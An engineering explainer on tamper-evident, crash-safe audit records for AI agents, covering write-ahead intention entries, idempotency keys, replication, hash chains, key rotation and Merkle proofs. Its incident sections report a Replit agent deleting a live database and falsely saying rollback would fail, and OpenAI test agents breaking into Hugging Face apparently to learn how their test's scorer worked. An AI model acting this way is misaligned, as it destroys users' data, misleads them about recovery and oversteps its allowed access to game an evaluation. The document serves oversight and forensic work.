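Each record should therefore include the name and version of its own format, and the lender should keep the format's definition in the same store as the documents. Sharif's draft has a field for the agent's software version but not for the format version. The core fields in Ojewale and colleagues' scheme also omit the format version, so an operator that uses either should add a field for it.

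When the format changes, it is safer to leave the old records alone and have the search software translate them as it reads them. Converting the records to the new format would change their hashes, so they would no longer match any fingerprint made in 2026.

### Searching structured records

Separate fields also make records easier to search. To measure the difference, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial agent logs and planted failures in them, including one in which a malicious instruction in a document led the agent to take a harmful action. They then looked for the evidence with a text search of plain logs and with a query on the named fields, and measured the precision of each method, which is the share of results that are relevant.

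| Search | Text search | Precision | Query on fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy check on the harmful action | 79 results, 1 relevant | 0.013 | 1.0 |
| Whether another agent had delegated the action | 13 results, 1 relevant | 0.077 | 1.0 |
| The step that pointed the agent at the wrong system | 2 results, 1 relevant | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The text search for policy checks did badly because it looked for general words that also appeared in unrelated events. The delegation question was harder because answering it meant following a link from the harmful action to an earlier event, and a text search can only find every event that mentions delegation.

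The result probably overstates the benefit. The researchers planted the failures, chose the questions and designed the fields that answered them. They compared their system with plain logs, not a mature commercial product. If the plain log included the name of the policy rule, an engineer who knew that name could have searched for it instead and got far fewer false results. The researchers also warn that part of the improvement comes from the query software.

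In the loan case, the lender needs only the applicant's application number to find her record. Separate fields become valuable when her lawyers ask how many other applicants the lender refused under the same policy version, on reports from the same bureau, with the same officer's approval. The lender can then answer with a single query. If the logs are plain text, somebody may have to read thousands of entries, and each side would probably dispute the count.

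## Writing the record so that a crash does not lose it

A record with all ten fields is no use if the machine fails before saving it. Suppose the lender's agent pays out another customer's approved loan. The bank accepts the payment, but the lender's server loses power a second later, before the recorder has saved its entry. When the server restarts, the money is gone and neither the lender's files nor the agent's software has any record of the payment, so the agent may pay again.

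Writing the entry first causes the opposite error. If the recorder saves "paid" and the power fails before the request goes out, the record describes a payment that never happened. The entry is on the lender's disk and the payment is on the bank's computers, so a crash can always happen after one is made and before the other. The remedy is to write one entry before the action and another after it.

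### Intention, action, outcome

1. The recorder writes an intention entry, which contains the details of the payment and a new, unique request key. It forces the entry onto the disk and waits until it is there.
2. The agent's software sends the payment request to the bank with the key attached.
3. When the bank replies, the recorder writes an outcome entry with the same key and forces that onto the disk too.
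4. After a restart, the software looks for every intention that has no outcome and settles each one with the bank before the agent does anything new.

The fourth step relies on the bank storing the keys. If a second request arrives with a key the bank has already stored, the bank returns the result of the first request and doesn't pay again. Engineers call a request idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

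| When the server fails | On the lender's disk | Did the bank pay? | What the software does on restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intention is on disk | Nothing, or a fragment | No | Starts the step again |
| After that, before the request leaves | Intention | No | Sends the request with the stored key |
| After the request leaves, before the reply arrives | Intention | Perhaps | Sends the request again with the same key |
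| After the reply arrives, before the outcome is on disk | Intention | Yes, if it accepted the request | Sends the request again and records the bank's first result |
| After the outcome is on disk | Intention and outcome | The outcome entry shows it | Nothing |

The three middle rows look identical on the lender's disk, so the software has to treat them alike. Sending the request again is safer than asking the bank whether it has received the key, because a delayed request could still arrive after the bank answers "no".

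The outcome of some actions stays unknown after a crash. Suppose the agent crashed while sending an email through a server that ignores idempotency keys and keeps no searchable log. A retry might send a duplicate, but without one the email might never be sent. The outcome entry should then read "unknown" and give the reason, so that a person can ask the recipient. If the software guessed "sent" or "failed" instead, the record might be false.

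*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system follows the same order for model calls, tool calls and messages, storing a record of each one before anything leaves the program. After a crash, the next run closes whatever the crashed run left open, using the same routine that handles an ordinary interruption. This is sensible because recovery code that runs only after a crash gets little testing. The design does not guarantee that each action happens exactly once. If the program crashes after a call takes effect but before its result is recorded, somebody must still reconcile the call or safely repeat it.

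The call to OpenAI needs an intention entry as well. If the lender's server fails while the model is answering, the software can call the model again, but it may get a different recommendation. The record should show both attempts. Otherwise a reader in 2028 couldn't tell whether the server crashed once or an employee repeated the request until the model recommended refusal.

The refusal itself is easier to protect, because "refused" goes into the lender's own database. If the recorder's entries are in the same database, the software can save both in one transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. A power failure then can't leave a refusal without a record. The transaction can't cover sending the letter to the applicant, so the letter still needs an intention entry and an outcome entry.

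Databases use write-ahead logging so that a crash does not leave a transaction half done. As *LogAct* (2026) explains, the database saves a description of each transaction to a log before it changes the stored data. After a crash, it reads the log, finishes the transactions that were fully logged and undoes the others. An intention entry also records an action before the agent takes it, but agents' actions mostly can't be undone this way. A database log has a fixed format with instructions for reversing each change, whereas an agent's action can be almost anything and has no ready-made way to reverse it.

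### How request keys go wrong

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes business tools that require a key for every action that changes something. The caller's key is built from selected details of the request, and if a tool receives the same key again within 24 hours, it returns its stored result. One reason the paper gives for requiring keys is that a language model may repeat a tool call because the earlier one has dropped out of its context.

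Both the time limit on keys and the way they are computed can cause problems after a crash. If a server failed on Friday evening and restarted on Monday, the tool would no longer have Friday's keys. If a key is computed from the amount and the customer, a repeated request and a second, genuine payment of the same size will have the same key. It is safer to generate each key once and read it back from the intention entry. The software should also read back the rest of the request, because a model asked to compose it again might change a detail.

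Agent payment protocols have had similar gaps. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) used Tamarin, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of events that break a stated rule. In one draft protocol, the service adds a charge to the customer's running total before it replies. If the reply gets lost and the customer's software asks again without a key that stays the same across retries, the service can count the charge twice. The paper's corrected version saves the key, the cost and the result in a single step. Another protocol required a key in its ordinary web interface but left it optional in the interface for agents' tools.

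### Getting an entry onto the disk

When a program saves a file, the operating system usually reports success before the data has reached the disk. It copies the data into memory and writes it to disk later, sometimes after half a minute, because this is much faster. If only the recorder crashes, the operating system still has the data and will write it to disk, but a power failure before then loses it.

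A forced write, called fsync on Linux and similar systems, makes the program wait until the drive reports that it has stored the data. If the report is correct, the entry will survive a power failure. Some drives report success while the data is still in temporary memory, so a recorder needs drives that can save the contents of that memory when the power fails. A new file also needs a forced write of the folder that lists it, or after a crash its data may be on the drive with no filename to find it by.

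On Linux, when a program retries a failed forced write, the retry may appear to succeed even though the data is lost. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, therefore stops after such an error and recovers from its log.

Waiting for a forced write usually takes a few milliseconds or less on a modern solid-state drive, which is negligible beside a model call that takes seconds. A busy recorder can also save many entries with one forced write.

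A crash during a write can leave an incomplete entry. The agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) keep a log of past outcomes with one entry per line, and the loading software skips any malformed line with a warning, so one damaged entry doesn't make the whole log unreadable. To preserve evidence, the recorder should also keep the damaged bytes and add an entry about the gap. After a restart, it has to start a new line, or the next entry will continue the broken one and the loader will skip both.

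Monitoring tools rarely do this. They commonly hold entries in an area of memory called a buffer and send them in batches so that the main program doesn't have to wait. With 50 entries a second and a batch every five seconds, a crash can lose 250 entries. If the receiving server is unreachable for long enough, the buffer fills up and the tool starts discarding entries while the agent keeps working. Losing these entries hardly affects an engineer's estimate of average response time, but one of them could be the loan officer's approval.

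### Histories that let software resume

A log of every step can also be used to restart an agent where it stopped. Several kinds of software already keep such histories, so using them as decision records is convenient, but they may not be adequate for that purpose.

One approach is event sourcing, which stores every change as an event and computes the current state from those events. An ordinary loan database would replace "under review" with "refused". An event-sourced one would keep "application received", "report fetched", "refusal recommended" and "refusal confirmed", and work out the loan's status by reading them in order. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies this to a whole agent, including its rules, tools and outputs. Model and tool responses from the log are also kept in a separate store, so the software can rebuild any run without calling the model again.

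*Springdrift* (2026) describes a similar system, which logs every model call, tool run and safety decision in files that it never edits in normal operation. By default, it loads up to 30 days of entries into memory at startup, and the agent's memory tools search those first. Anyone looking for an 18-month-old decision would need to search the files directly.

Event logs can also leave out too much. *ESAA* (2026) describes a scheme for coding agents with 15 types of event, including separate ones for starting an attempt, the agent's proposed change and a rejected output. One case study used only five. According to the paper, readers could infer internal steps, such as writing a file, from two entries showing that an agent had claimed and completed a task. But if a crash leaves a claimed task with no completion entry, readers can't tell whether the agent changed the file.

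Checkpoints are saved copies of an agent's state at particular moments. LangGraph, a library for building agents, saves them through components called checkpointers. The simplest one keeps them only in memory, so a restart erases them. Durable execution engines, such as Temporal and Restate, go further by recording the result of every operation that might come out differently a second time, such as a model call. After a crash, the engine reruns the program from the start but uses the recorded results for the steps that had finished.

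Software that resumes from a checkpoint sometimes repeats finished work. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports a test of CrewAI, another agent library, in which the first of two steps finished, the library saved a checkpoint and the second step failed. According to CrewAI's documentation, completed work would not run again, but when the researchers resumed from the checkpoint, the first step did. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the saved state looked correct. The researchers noticed the repeat because they counted the step's effects outside the library. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), LangGraph can repeat a payment when it recovers from a crash in the middle of a step, because its checkpointer saves the state only when the step is complete.

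A history can also be enough for restarting and still be a poor decision record. If the lender's program treats the whole loan assessment as one operation, the engine may store only the application number as the input and "refuse" as the result, leaving out the credit report and the policy. *AgentRewind* (2026) comes much closer to what the lender needs. Its software writes one record for each model or tool call. For a model call, the record contains the full messages, settings, tool definitions and reply. For a tool call, it contains the arguments, the returned value and any error. The lender would still have to add what the loan officer saw and which policy version was in force.

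Overwriting can destroy even a detailed history. TanStack's *Chat Persistence*, a guide for developers of chat software, explains that the software treats any request that contains messages as the full conversation, and replaces the stored conversation with the new version when the run finishes. A developer who sends only the latest message therefore erases everything before it. If the lender's software had shortened the conversation first, the short version would replace the original.

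Pruning, the automatic removal of old entries, is more predictable. Temporal deletes the history of a finished process after a period that the operator sets. If a team chose 30 days to save space, the history would be gone by the time the applicant complained. The team can prevent this by copying each history into the decision records before that period ends.

Code changes do subtler damage, because the history contains the results of steps that the code defines. Suppose the lender adds an income check in January 2027, between the model's answer and the officer's approval. If somebody runs the November history through the new code, Temporal will stop with an error at the first step that doesn't match. An event-sourced system may lack this safeguard and could calculate a different loan status from the same events. The lender can still read the old entries, but it needs the 2026 version of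 the code to interpret them. It should also store the status the program reached at the time as a separate entry.

### Copies on other machines

A forced write protects an entry only as long as the disk works, so operators also replicate records, which means continually copying them to a second machine. With asynchronous replication, the first machine carries on without waiting for the second. If the copy is 2 seconds behind and the recorder writes 50 records a second, the failure of the first machine can lose

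2 seconds × 50 records per second = 100 records.

With two entries per action, those records cover about 50 actions. They are also the newest, so they include the actions the agent was taking when the machine failed.

This undermines the four-step procedure. The recorder forced each intention onto the first machine's disk before the agent acted, but the second machine takes over without the last 100 records. Its software finds no unfinished payments to settle with the bank, even though the bank may have paid several. Synchronous replication prevents this by making the recorder wait until both machines have the intention. This often takes a millisecond or two between neighbouring data centres and far longer between continents.

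An operator can reserve synchronous copying for records of intentions to pay, refuse or delete something, and accept a short delay for everything else. It should base its estimate of losses on the longest delay it has measured, since copies tend to fall behind when the system is under strain. If the first machine comes back, staff should save the 100 records that only it holds before it rejoins, because some databases discard entries that the other machine doesn't have.

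Replication also spreads mistakes. If an agent deletes a table of decision records, the replica will delete it 2 seconds later. Backups from earlier dates protect against this, unless the same login can delete them too. A single stolen or misused login could then erase every copy. Copies could also be lost together if they are all in one building, under one cloud account that might close, or on one faulty version of the storage software. At least one copy should therefore be in a separate account, where neither the agent nor the people who run it have permission to delete anything.

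### Stopping the agent or carrying on

If the disk fills up or the recorder crashes, the operator can either stop the agent or let it work without records. Engineers call the first choice failing closed and the second failing open.

A service that fails open can lose records without anyone noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI moved part of its developer platform to new services, one of which lacked a setting it needed to publish audit logs. According to OpenAI, the service kept working but silently dropped events such as new access keys, new users and changed limits. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alarm for a fall in the number of events. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers complained, and had a fix in place a little over two hours later.

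OpenAI could rebuild some of the missing entries from other data, but it could not recover who had made the changes, from what address or with which key, because no other system had stored those details. For several kinds of change, it could reconstruct only the latest update. A lender with the same fault could tell a court that it had refused an applicant but not who had approved the refusal.

Failing closed makes the agent depend on one more component. If the recorder works 99.9% of the time and the agent stops whenever it doesn't, the agent is down for almost nine hours a year. For a loan refusal, the delay does little harm because the applicant can wait a few hours. For an agent that blocks fraudulent payments or watches hospital alarms, an hour's stop could do more harm than an hour without records. Frequent stops also give staff a reason to switch the recorder off.

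Some software decides separately for each write whether to stop or carry on if it fails. TanStack's library tries to save the user's question at the start of a run but carries on if this fails, because it will save the whole conversation at the end. It does not ignore a failed save at the end, or when the run pauses for a person's approval. A lender could similarly let its agent keep reading files during a recorder failure but block any irreversible action. A small emergency log on the agent's own machine would cover many short failures, so the agent would not have to stop or carry on without a record.

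*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and logs each decision to allow or block a call. The design fails closed, because the tools accept requests only from this program and the agent can't act while the program is down. Racioppi plans to test this by restarting the program and making its decision service fail while agents are working, then comparing the calls the tools received with the log entries. He aims for a record of every call and would treat any gap as a defect. The system is still under construction, and he reports no results. Neither planned fault is a power failure that loses unsaved data, which is the case where forced writes matter.

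### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by chatting with an AI, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an article saying that he had built his application entirely on Replit, using its database and its agent. The data, the agent that deleted it and the means of recovery were therefore all on one company's platform.

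The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data manually, while LatestLY quotes his post saying that "the rollback did work". In both accounts, the agent was wrong. Replit's chief executive said that the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. An operator should therefore find out what backups exist from a list that doesn't depend on the agent, ideally before needing them.

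Restoring Lemkin's contacts could in principle also have erased the conversation that led to their deletion. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback discards later database changes and the "AI conversation context". Lemkin had the conversation because he kept his own copy, which he posted online, as Tom's Hardware reports. But he lacked dependable information about the backups. Although Replit had the backups, its chief executive still had to promise a review to determine exactly what had happened.

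In *L3M*, a rewind is a new record that retracts earlier ones, so the log still shows what the agent did before it returned to an old state.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence was split between the two companies.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a timeline that the company built from more than 17,000 recorded events. A fuller version followed on 27 July and covers about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover", over four and a half days, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform's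 logs. The figure therefore counts only the actions with surviving evidence, and the agents may have taken more.

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that the company had already cancelled them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with the short update OpenAI published at about the same time. Hugging Face also asked for the agents' traces, which OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release when eWeek published *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*.

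METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to much of the evidence that Hugging Face lacked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, all supplied by OpenAI. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could request more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. For their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by keyword.

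The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. A recorder that put the time on every entry would have made the estimates unnecessary.

Most of the transcripts also had small gaps. METR attributes these partly to resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran. A reset wiped the recent part of a transcript. A recorder outside the container that forced each entry to disk would probably have saved those parts. To estimate the loss, METR picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents'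 activity on the board.

The two sets of records led to different accounts of the agents' aim. Hugging Face worked from the agents' actions and inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test they were taking. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's account isn't certain either, because reasoning traces can omit causes, but Hugging Face had no comparable text to check its account against.

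## Detecting later changes with hash chains and Merkle trees

Forced writes and spare copies can keep the lender's records from being lost before 2028, but anyone with permission to edit the files can still change them. A hash reveals an edit only if whoever made the edit can't also replace the hash.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the recorder wrote three entries for the loan as a hash chain, in which each entry after the first contains the hash of the previous one. The four-character hashes here are invented, and real ones are usually 64 characters long.

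| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, credit report fetched | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03, model recommends refusal: unpaid debt | 7c1e | b42a |
| 3 | 14:06, loan officer confirms refusal | b42a | 09f5 |

Each entry stores a copy of the previous entry's hash, and the recorder computes the entry's own hash from that copy and the entry's content. Anyone checking the file runs two tests on every entry. The content test recomputes the entry's own hash and compares it with the stored one. The link test compares the entry's copy of the previous hash with the hash stored in the previous entry.

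Before the hearing, an employee changes "unpaid debt" in entry 2 to "low income". The altered entry hashes to d3c8, but the file still has b42a, so entry 2 fails the content test. The employee replaces b42a with d3c8, and entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still has b42a as its previous hash and fails the link test. The employee updates that value too, which changes entry 3 and makes it fail the content test. After the employee recomputes entry 3's hash, the whole file passes because no entry follows it.

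A forger therefore has to recompute every hash after the edit, which takes very little time. AuditWeave, the record-keeping library that Nakrani describes, took about 3.9 seconds to record 100,000 entries on one processor core, so rebuilding a chain of that length would take roughly as long. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could rebuild the chain.

AuditWeave's own tests involved a less determined forger, who did not recompute the later hashes after making a change. Nakrani edited, swapped, deleted and inserted entries, with 500 trials of each, and the library detected all 2,000 changes. An inserted entry is the hardest to notice because the forger can give it the correct previous hash, but the genuine entry after it then fails the link test. Presumably none of the deletions removed only the final entry, because that would leave a shorter chain that passes every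 test.

A bare chain can still reveal accidental changes and tampering by someone who can change one entry but not the rest. In the loan case, the greater risk is an administrator who can rewrite the whole file. If the court had recorded the final hash, 09f5, in November 2026, the administrator's new chain would end in a different hash, exposing the forgery.

### Replacing the key after every entry

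A recorder can also add a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry. A MAC is a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key, and only someone with the key can produce or check it. An employee who can edit the file but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid tag for an altered entry.

However, the recorder needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over its machine also gets the key and can put valid tags on forged versions of old entries. Bellare and Yee addressed this problem in 1997. According to *Accountability of Things* (2023), they coined the term "forward integrity" for logs in which someone who steals the current key can't forge older entries. *EmLog* (2017) explains that their recorder replaces its key at regular intervals.

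Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, replace the key after every entry. An earlier version of their work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the method in detail:

1. Before the log begins, the recorder agrees a starting key, K₁, with a trusted machine somewhere else.
2. The recorder writes entry 1 and uses K₁ to compute a tag on the latest hash in the chain. Because that hash depends on all earlier entries, each tag covers them too.
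3. The recorder computes K₂ = hash("Increment Hash", K₁) and permanently overwrites K₁ with it.
4. It tags entry 2 with K₂, replaces K₂ with K₃, and continues in the same way.

Suppose an intruder takes over the lender's machine at 14:30, after the three loan entries. The only key on it is K₄. To alter entry 2 without detection, the intruder would have to recover K₂ by running the hash function backwards twice, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The trusted machine still has K₁, so it can hash K₁ once to get K₂ and find that the altered entry doesn't match its tag.

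The method also hides earlier entries from the intruder. The recorder encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's authentication key and its type. The trusted machine can therefore give a court's expert the keys to only the three loan entries, so she can read them but cannot alter them or read any others.

Checking an entry late in the log requires deriving all the keys before it, because each key comes from the previous one. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists this as a practical drawback, along with the work of managing keys on small devices. The extra computation hardly matters on a lender's server, since an ordinary computer can derive a million keys in about a second.

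### Limits of replacing keys

An intruder who has K₄ can compute every later key and so put valid tags on any new entry. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an intruder takes control, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants. The record of the refusal is protected if somebody broke into the lender's recorder on 4 November, but an intruder who broke in on 2 November could have written that record.

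The court would therefore need to know when the break-in happened, but the log is unreliable evidence of that. A careful intruder can leave the old entries alone and let the recorder keep running normally. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that an intruder might even log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would make entries made in between look trustworthy.

Replacing the key less often leaves more entries exposed. If the recorder changes its key every hour, an intruder who steals the key at 14:59 can also forge the entries written since 14:00.

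No key can stop an intruder from deleting entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Deleting entries from the middle of the log breaks the chain, but deleting them from the end, known as truncation, is harder to detect because the remaining log is still valid. The trusted machine can detect the loss only if it already had a record that the missing entries existed.

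A finished log should end with a closing entry, which an intruder can't forge at an earlier position because the key for that position is gone. A missing closing entry can therefore mean that someone truncated the log or that the machine lost power. Ma and colleagues later proposed FssAgg, which combines the separate tags into one running tag. The recorder keeps only the latest running tag, so an intruder who cuts off the end of the log can't work out the correct tag for the shorter log.

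All these schemes have a more basic problem for the applicant, because they assume that the recorder can be trusted until somebody breaks into it. The lender set up the recorder and could have kept a copy of K₁, which would let it derive every key and forge the whole log. The scheme would help her only if somebody independent supplied the key and the lender could not copy it before the recorder overwrote it.

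Even an honest lender can keep old keys by accident. A nightly backup of the recorder's disk may include the current key, and anyone who steals that backup can forge every entry written since. Keeping the key only in memory avoids this, but a power failure then destroys the key, and the recorder has to start a new log with a new one.

Schneier and Kelsey say the problem their method solves doesn't arise when a recorder can send each entry straight to the trusted machine over a fast, dependable connection. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which contact a bank only occasionally. A lender's server is nearly always online, so replacing keys is more useful to the lender as protection during network failures than as the main safeguard.

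### A Merkle tree of eight entries

A hash chain also makes it awkward to prove that one record belongs to a long log. Suppose a court has the final hash of a chain of eight entries and wants to check entry 3. Its expert has to recompute every link from entry 3 onwards, so she needs the later entries, or at least a hash of each one's content. In a log of millions of entries, she would need a lot of data about other customers.

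A Merkle tree shortens the work by hashing each entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In this diagram, a is the hash of entry 1, b is the hash of entry 2, and ab is the hash of a and b joined.

```
                root
             /        \
         abcd          efgh
        /    \        /    \
      ab      cd    ef      gh
     /  \    /  \  /  \    /  \
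    a    b  c    d e   f  g    h
    1    2  3    4 5   6  7    8
```

Suppose the applicant's record is entry 3 and the court obtained the root in November 2026. The lender gives the expert the record and three hashes: d, ab and efgh. This set of hashes is called an inclusion proof. The expert then:

1. hashes the record to get c;
2. hashes c with d to get cd;
3. hashes ab with cd to get abcd;
4. hashes abcd with efgh and compares the result with the court's root.

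The proof is three 32-byte hashes, or 96 bytes in total, and the expert doesn't need to see any of the other seven records. If the result matches, the record was in the log when the recorder computed the root, and nobody has changed it since. To pass off an altered record, the lender would need three other hashes that still led to the old root, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give exact rules for building such a tree in *RFC 9162*. They wrote the rules for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but they note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Before hashing, the software puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could pass off the 64 bytes that make up a and b as an entry in the log.

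When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the tree in *RFC 9162* is lopsided. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built instead repeats the last hash to fill the gap. Under that rule, a log of three entries has the same root as a log of four in which the last entry appears twice. The copy would be detectable in their log because each event has its own sequence number, but the rule would be worrying for a log of payments without such numbers.

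### How the proofs grow

Doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes |

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tree of this kind on a log of 80 million events. Their program needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log. A hash chain would have needed about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. The 3-kilobyte proof is larger than the table suggests, probably in part because it also contains hashes on the path to the log's newest event.

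A small proof can still be slow to produce. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records the actions of AI agents on a person's own computer. Its proofs were the expected size, 14 hashes for 10,000 entries. But the program loaded every hash in the log to produce each proof, so the time rose from 0.03 milliseconds with 10 entries to 19 milliseconds with 10,000. It also loaded every hash to add an entry, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. This is a flaw in one early implementation, and loading only the necessary hashes would fix it.

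### Proving that a new log extends an old one

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the log that produced a particular root. The lender could alter entry 3, build a new tree from the altered log and give the court a valid proof for the new root. To rule this out, the court can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with the same entries as the old one.

Suppose the log had six entries when the court received its root. That root was the hash of abcd and ef. The log now has eight entries and the root in the diagram. The lender supplies three hashes: abcd, ef and gh. The expert then:

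1. hashes abcd with ef and compares the result with the old root;
2. hashes ef with gh to get efgh;
3. hashes abcd with efgh and compares the result with the new root.

She uses the same abcd and ef to compute both roots, so the first six entries must be the same in both logs. If the lender had changed entry 3, abcd would be different in the new log, and no single value of abcd could produce both roots.

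According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the longest possible inclusion proof, so a log of a million entries needs no more than 21 hashes. To make the same check on a hash chain, the expert would need data from every entry added since the old root. Once she has verified the consistency proof, she can discard the old root and keep only the new one.

Crosby and Wallach stress that these proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. If the lender knew that nobody would ever check a particular root, it could change the entries that only that root covered. But an outsider doesn't need to check every root. If the outsider checks one in ten at random and the lender tampers with 20 roots, the outsider has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of missing all of them.

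### Proving that a search result is complete

The applicant's lawyers may ask for the records of every loan the lender refused, and they have reason to worry that it will leave out the embarrassing ones. Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets the lender prove that search results include every matching entry.

The recorder marks each refusal with a flag when it writes the entry. It also flags every hash in the tree that has a flagged entry below it, and includes the flags in the hashing. If only entries 3 and 6 are refusals, the lender supplies those two records, along with the hashes ab, d, e and gh marked as unflagged. The expert can compute the root from these and confirm that the tree contains no third refusal. If the lender removed the flag from another refusal, the hashes above it would change and the root would no longer match.

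The same technique works for amounts. If each hash is stored with the largest loan amount below it in the tree, the lender can prove that it has listed every loan above £50,000. However, the operator has to choose the searchable properties when it creates the log, and the proof relies on the recorder having set the flags correctly. If the recorder had labelled a refusal as "withdrawn by applicant", a provably complete list of refusals would leave it out.

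### What tamper evidence costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of each layer of their recorder by adding the layers one at a time. They recorded 10,000 artificial agent events with each configuration and repeated this 30 times with different events.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
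| Eight fields in binary format | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| The same, with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| The same, with a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full system, which also signs each root for publication | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. The paper's abstract describes the totals as what the system "adds". The small differences in median time between the last three rows are noise.

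The median times don't reflect the slowest work, because the recorder builds a tree and signs the root only on every hundredth event. If each of those events takes 30 milliseconds, the average over all events is about 350 microseconds, roughly seven times the median. An operator could do the signing in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait.

The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real coding sessions. The full system took about 14 microseconds longer than the plain log on these events. This gap differed from the one for the artificial events because the real events had fewer fields filled in.

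Nakrani reports an overhead of the same order. AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds per event, or about 44,600 events a second on one core. The comparison program took 0.24 microseconds, which makes AuditWeave 93 times slower. The ratio is this large mainly because the comparison program only appended each event to a list in memory, without saving it to a file.

Saving records to disk usually takes longer than hashing them. PunkGo, which stores each action in a database, took about 1.3 milliseconds for most kinds of action and processed around 400 actions a second. Zhang attributes most of this time to storage. Digital signatures can also take longer than hashes. Crosby and Wallach's program processed 1,750 events a second when it signed a new root for each one, and 10,500 when other machines did the signing. Signing one root for every hundred events, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, avoids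 most of the signing time.

All these delays are small next to the model's running time. If the model takes two seconds to assess the applicant, that is about 42,000 times as long as the full flight recorder's median of 47.6 microseconds. Even the slow events, at 30 milliseconds, would add only 1.5% to the wait. The storage needed is also small: with 50,000 applications a year and ten events for each, an extra 240 bytes per event comes to 120 megabytes a year. Delay and storage are therefore poor reasons for a lender to leave out tamper evidence.

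### What the checks detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether each configuration would reveal tampering. They made each kind of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Eight were spread through the log, and the other two were its last two events.

| Change | Plain log or fields only | Hash chain | Merkle tree | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
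| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the configurations raised a false alarm on an unaltered log. The 90% figure means the chain missed one position in ten, which was the last event both times. In this design, each event is checked using the hash stored in the next event. No event follows the last one, so editing or deleting it breaks no link. AuditWeave stores each entry's own hash inside the entry, so it would detect an edit to the last entry unless the forger also recomputed the hash.

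If the researchers had tested an edit at every position in the log, the chain would have detected 99.99% of the edits. That higher figure would be no more reassuring, because the newest entry is often the one an intruder most wants to change.

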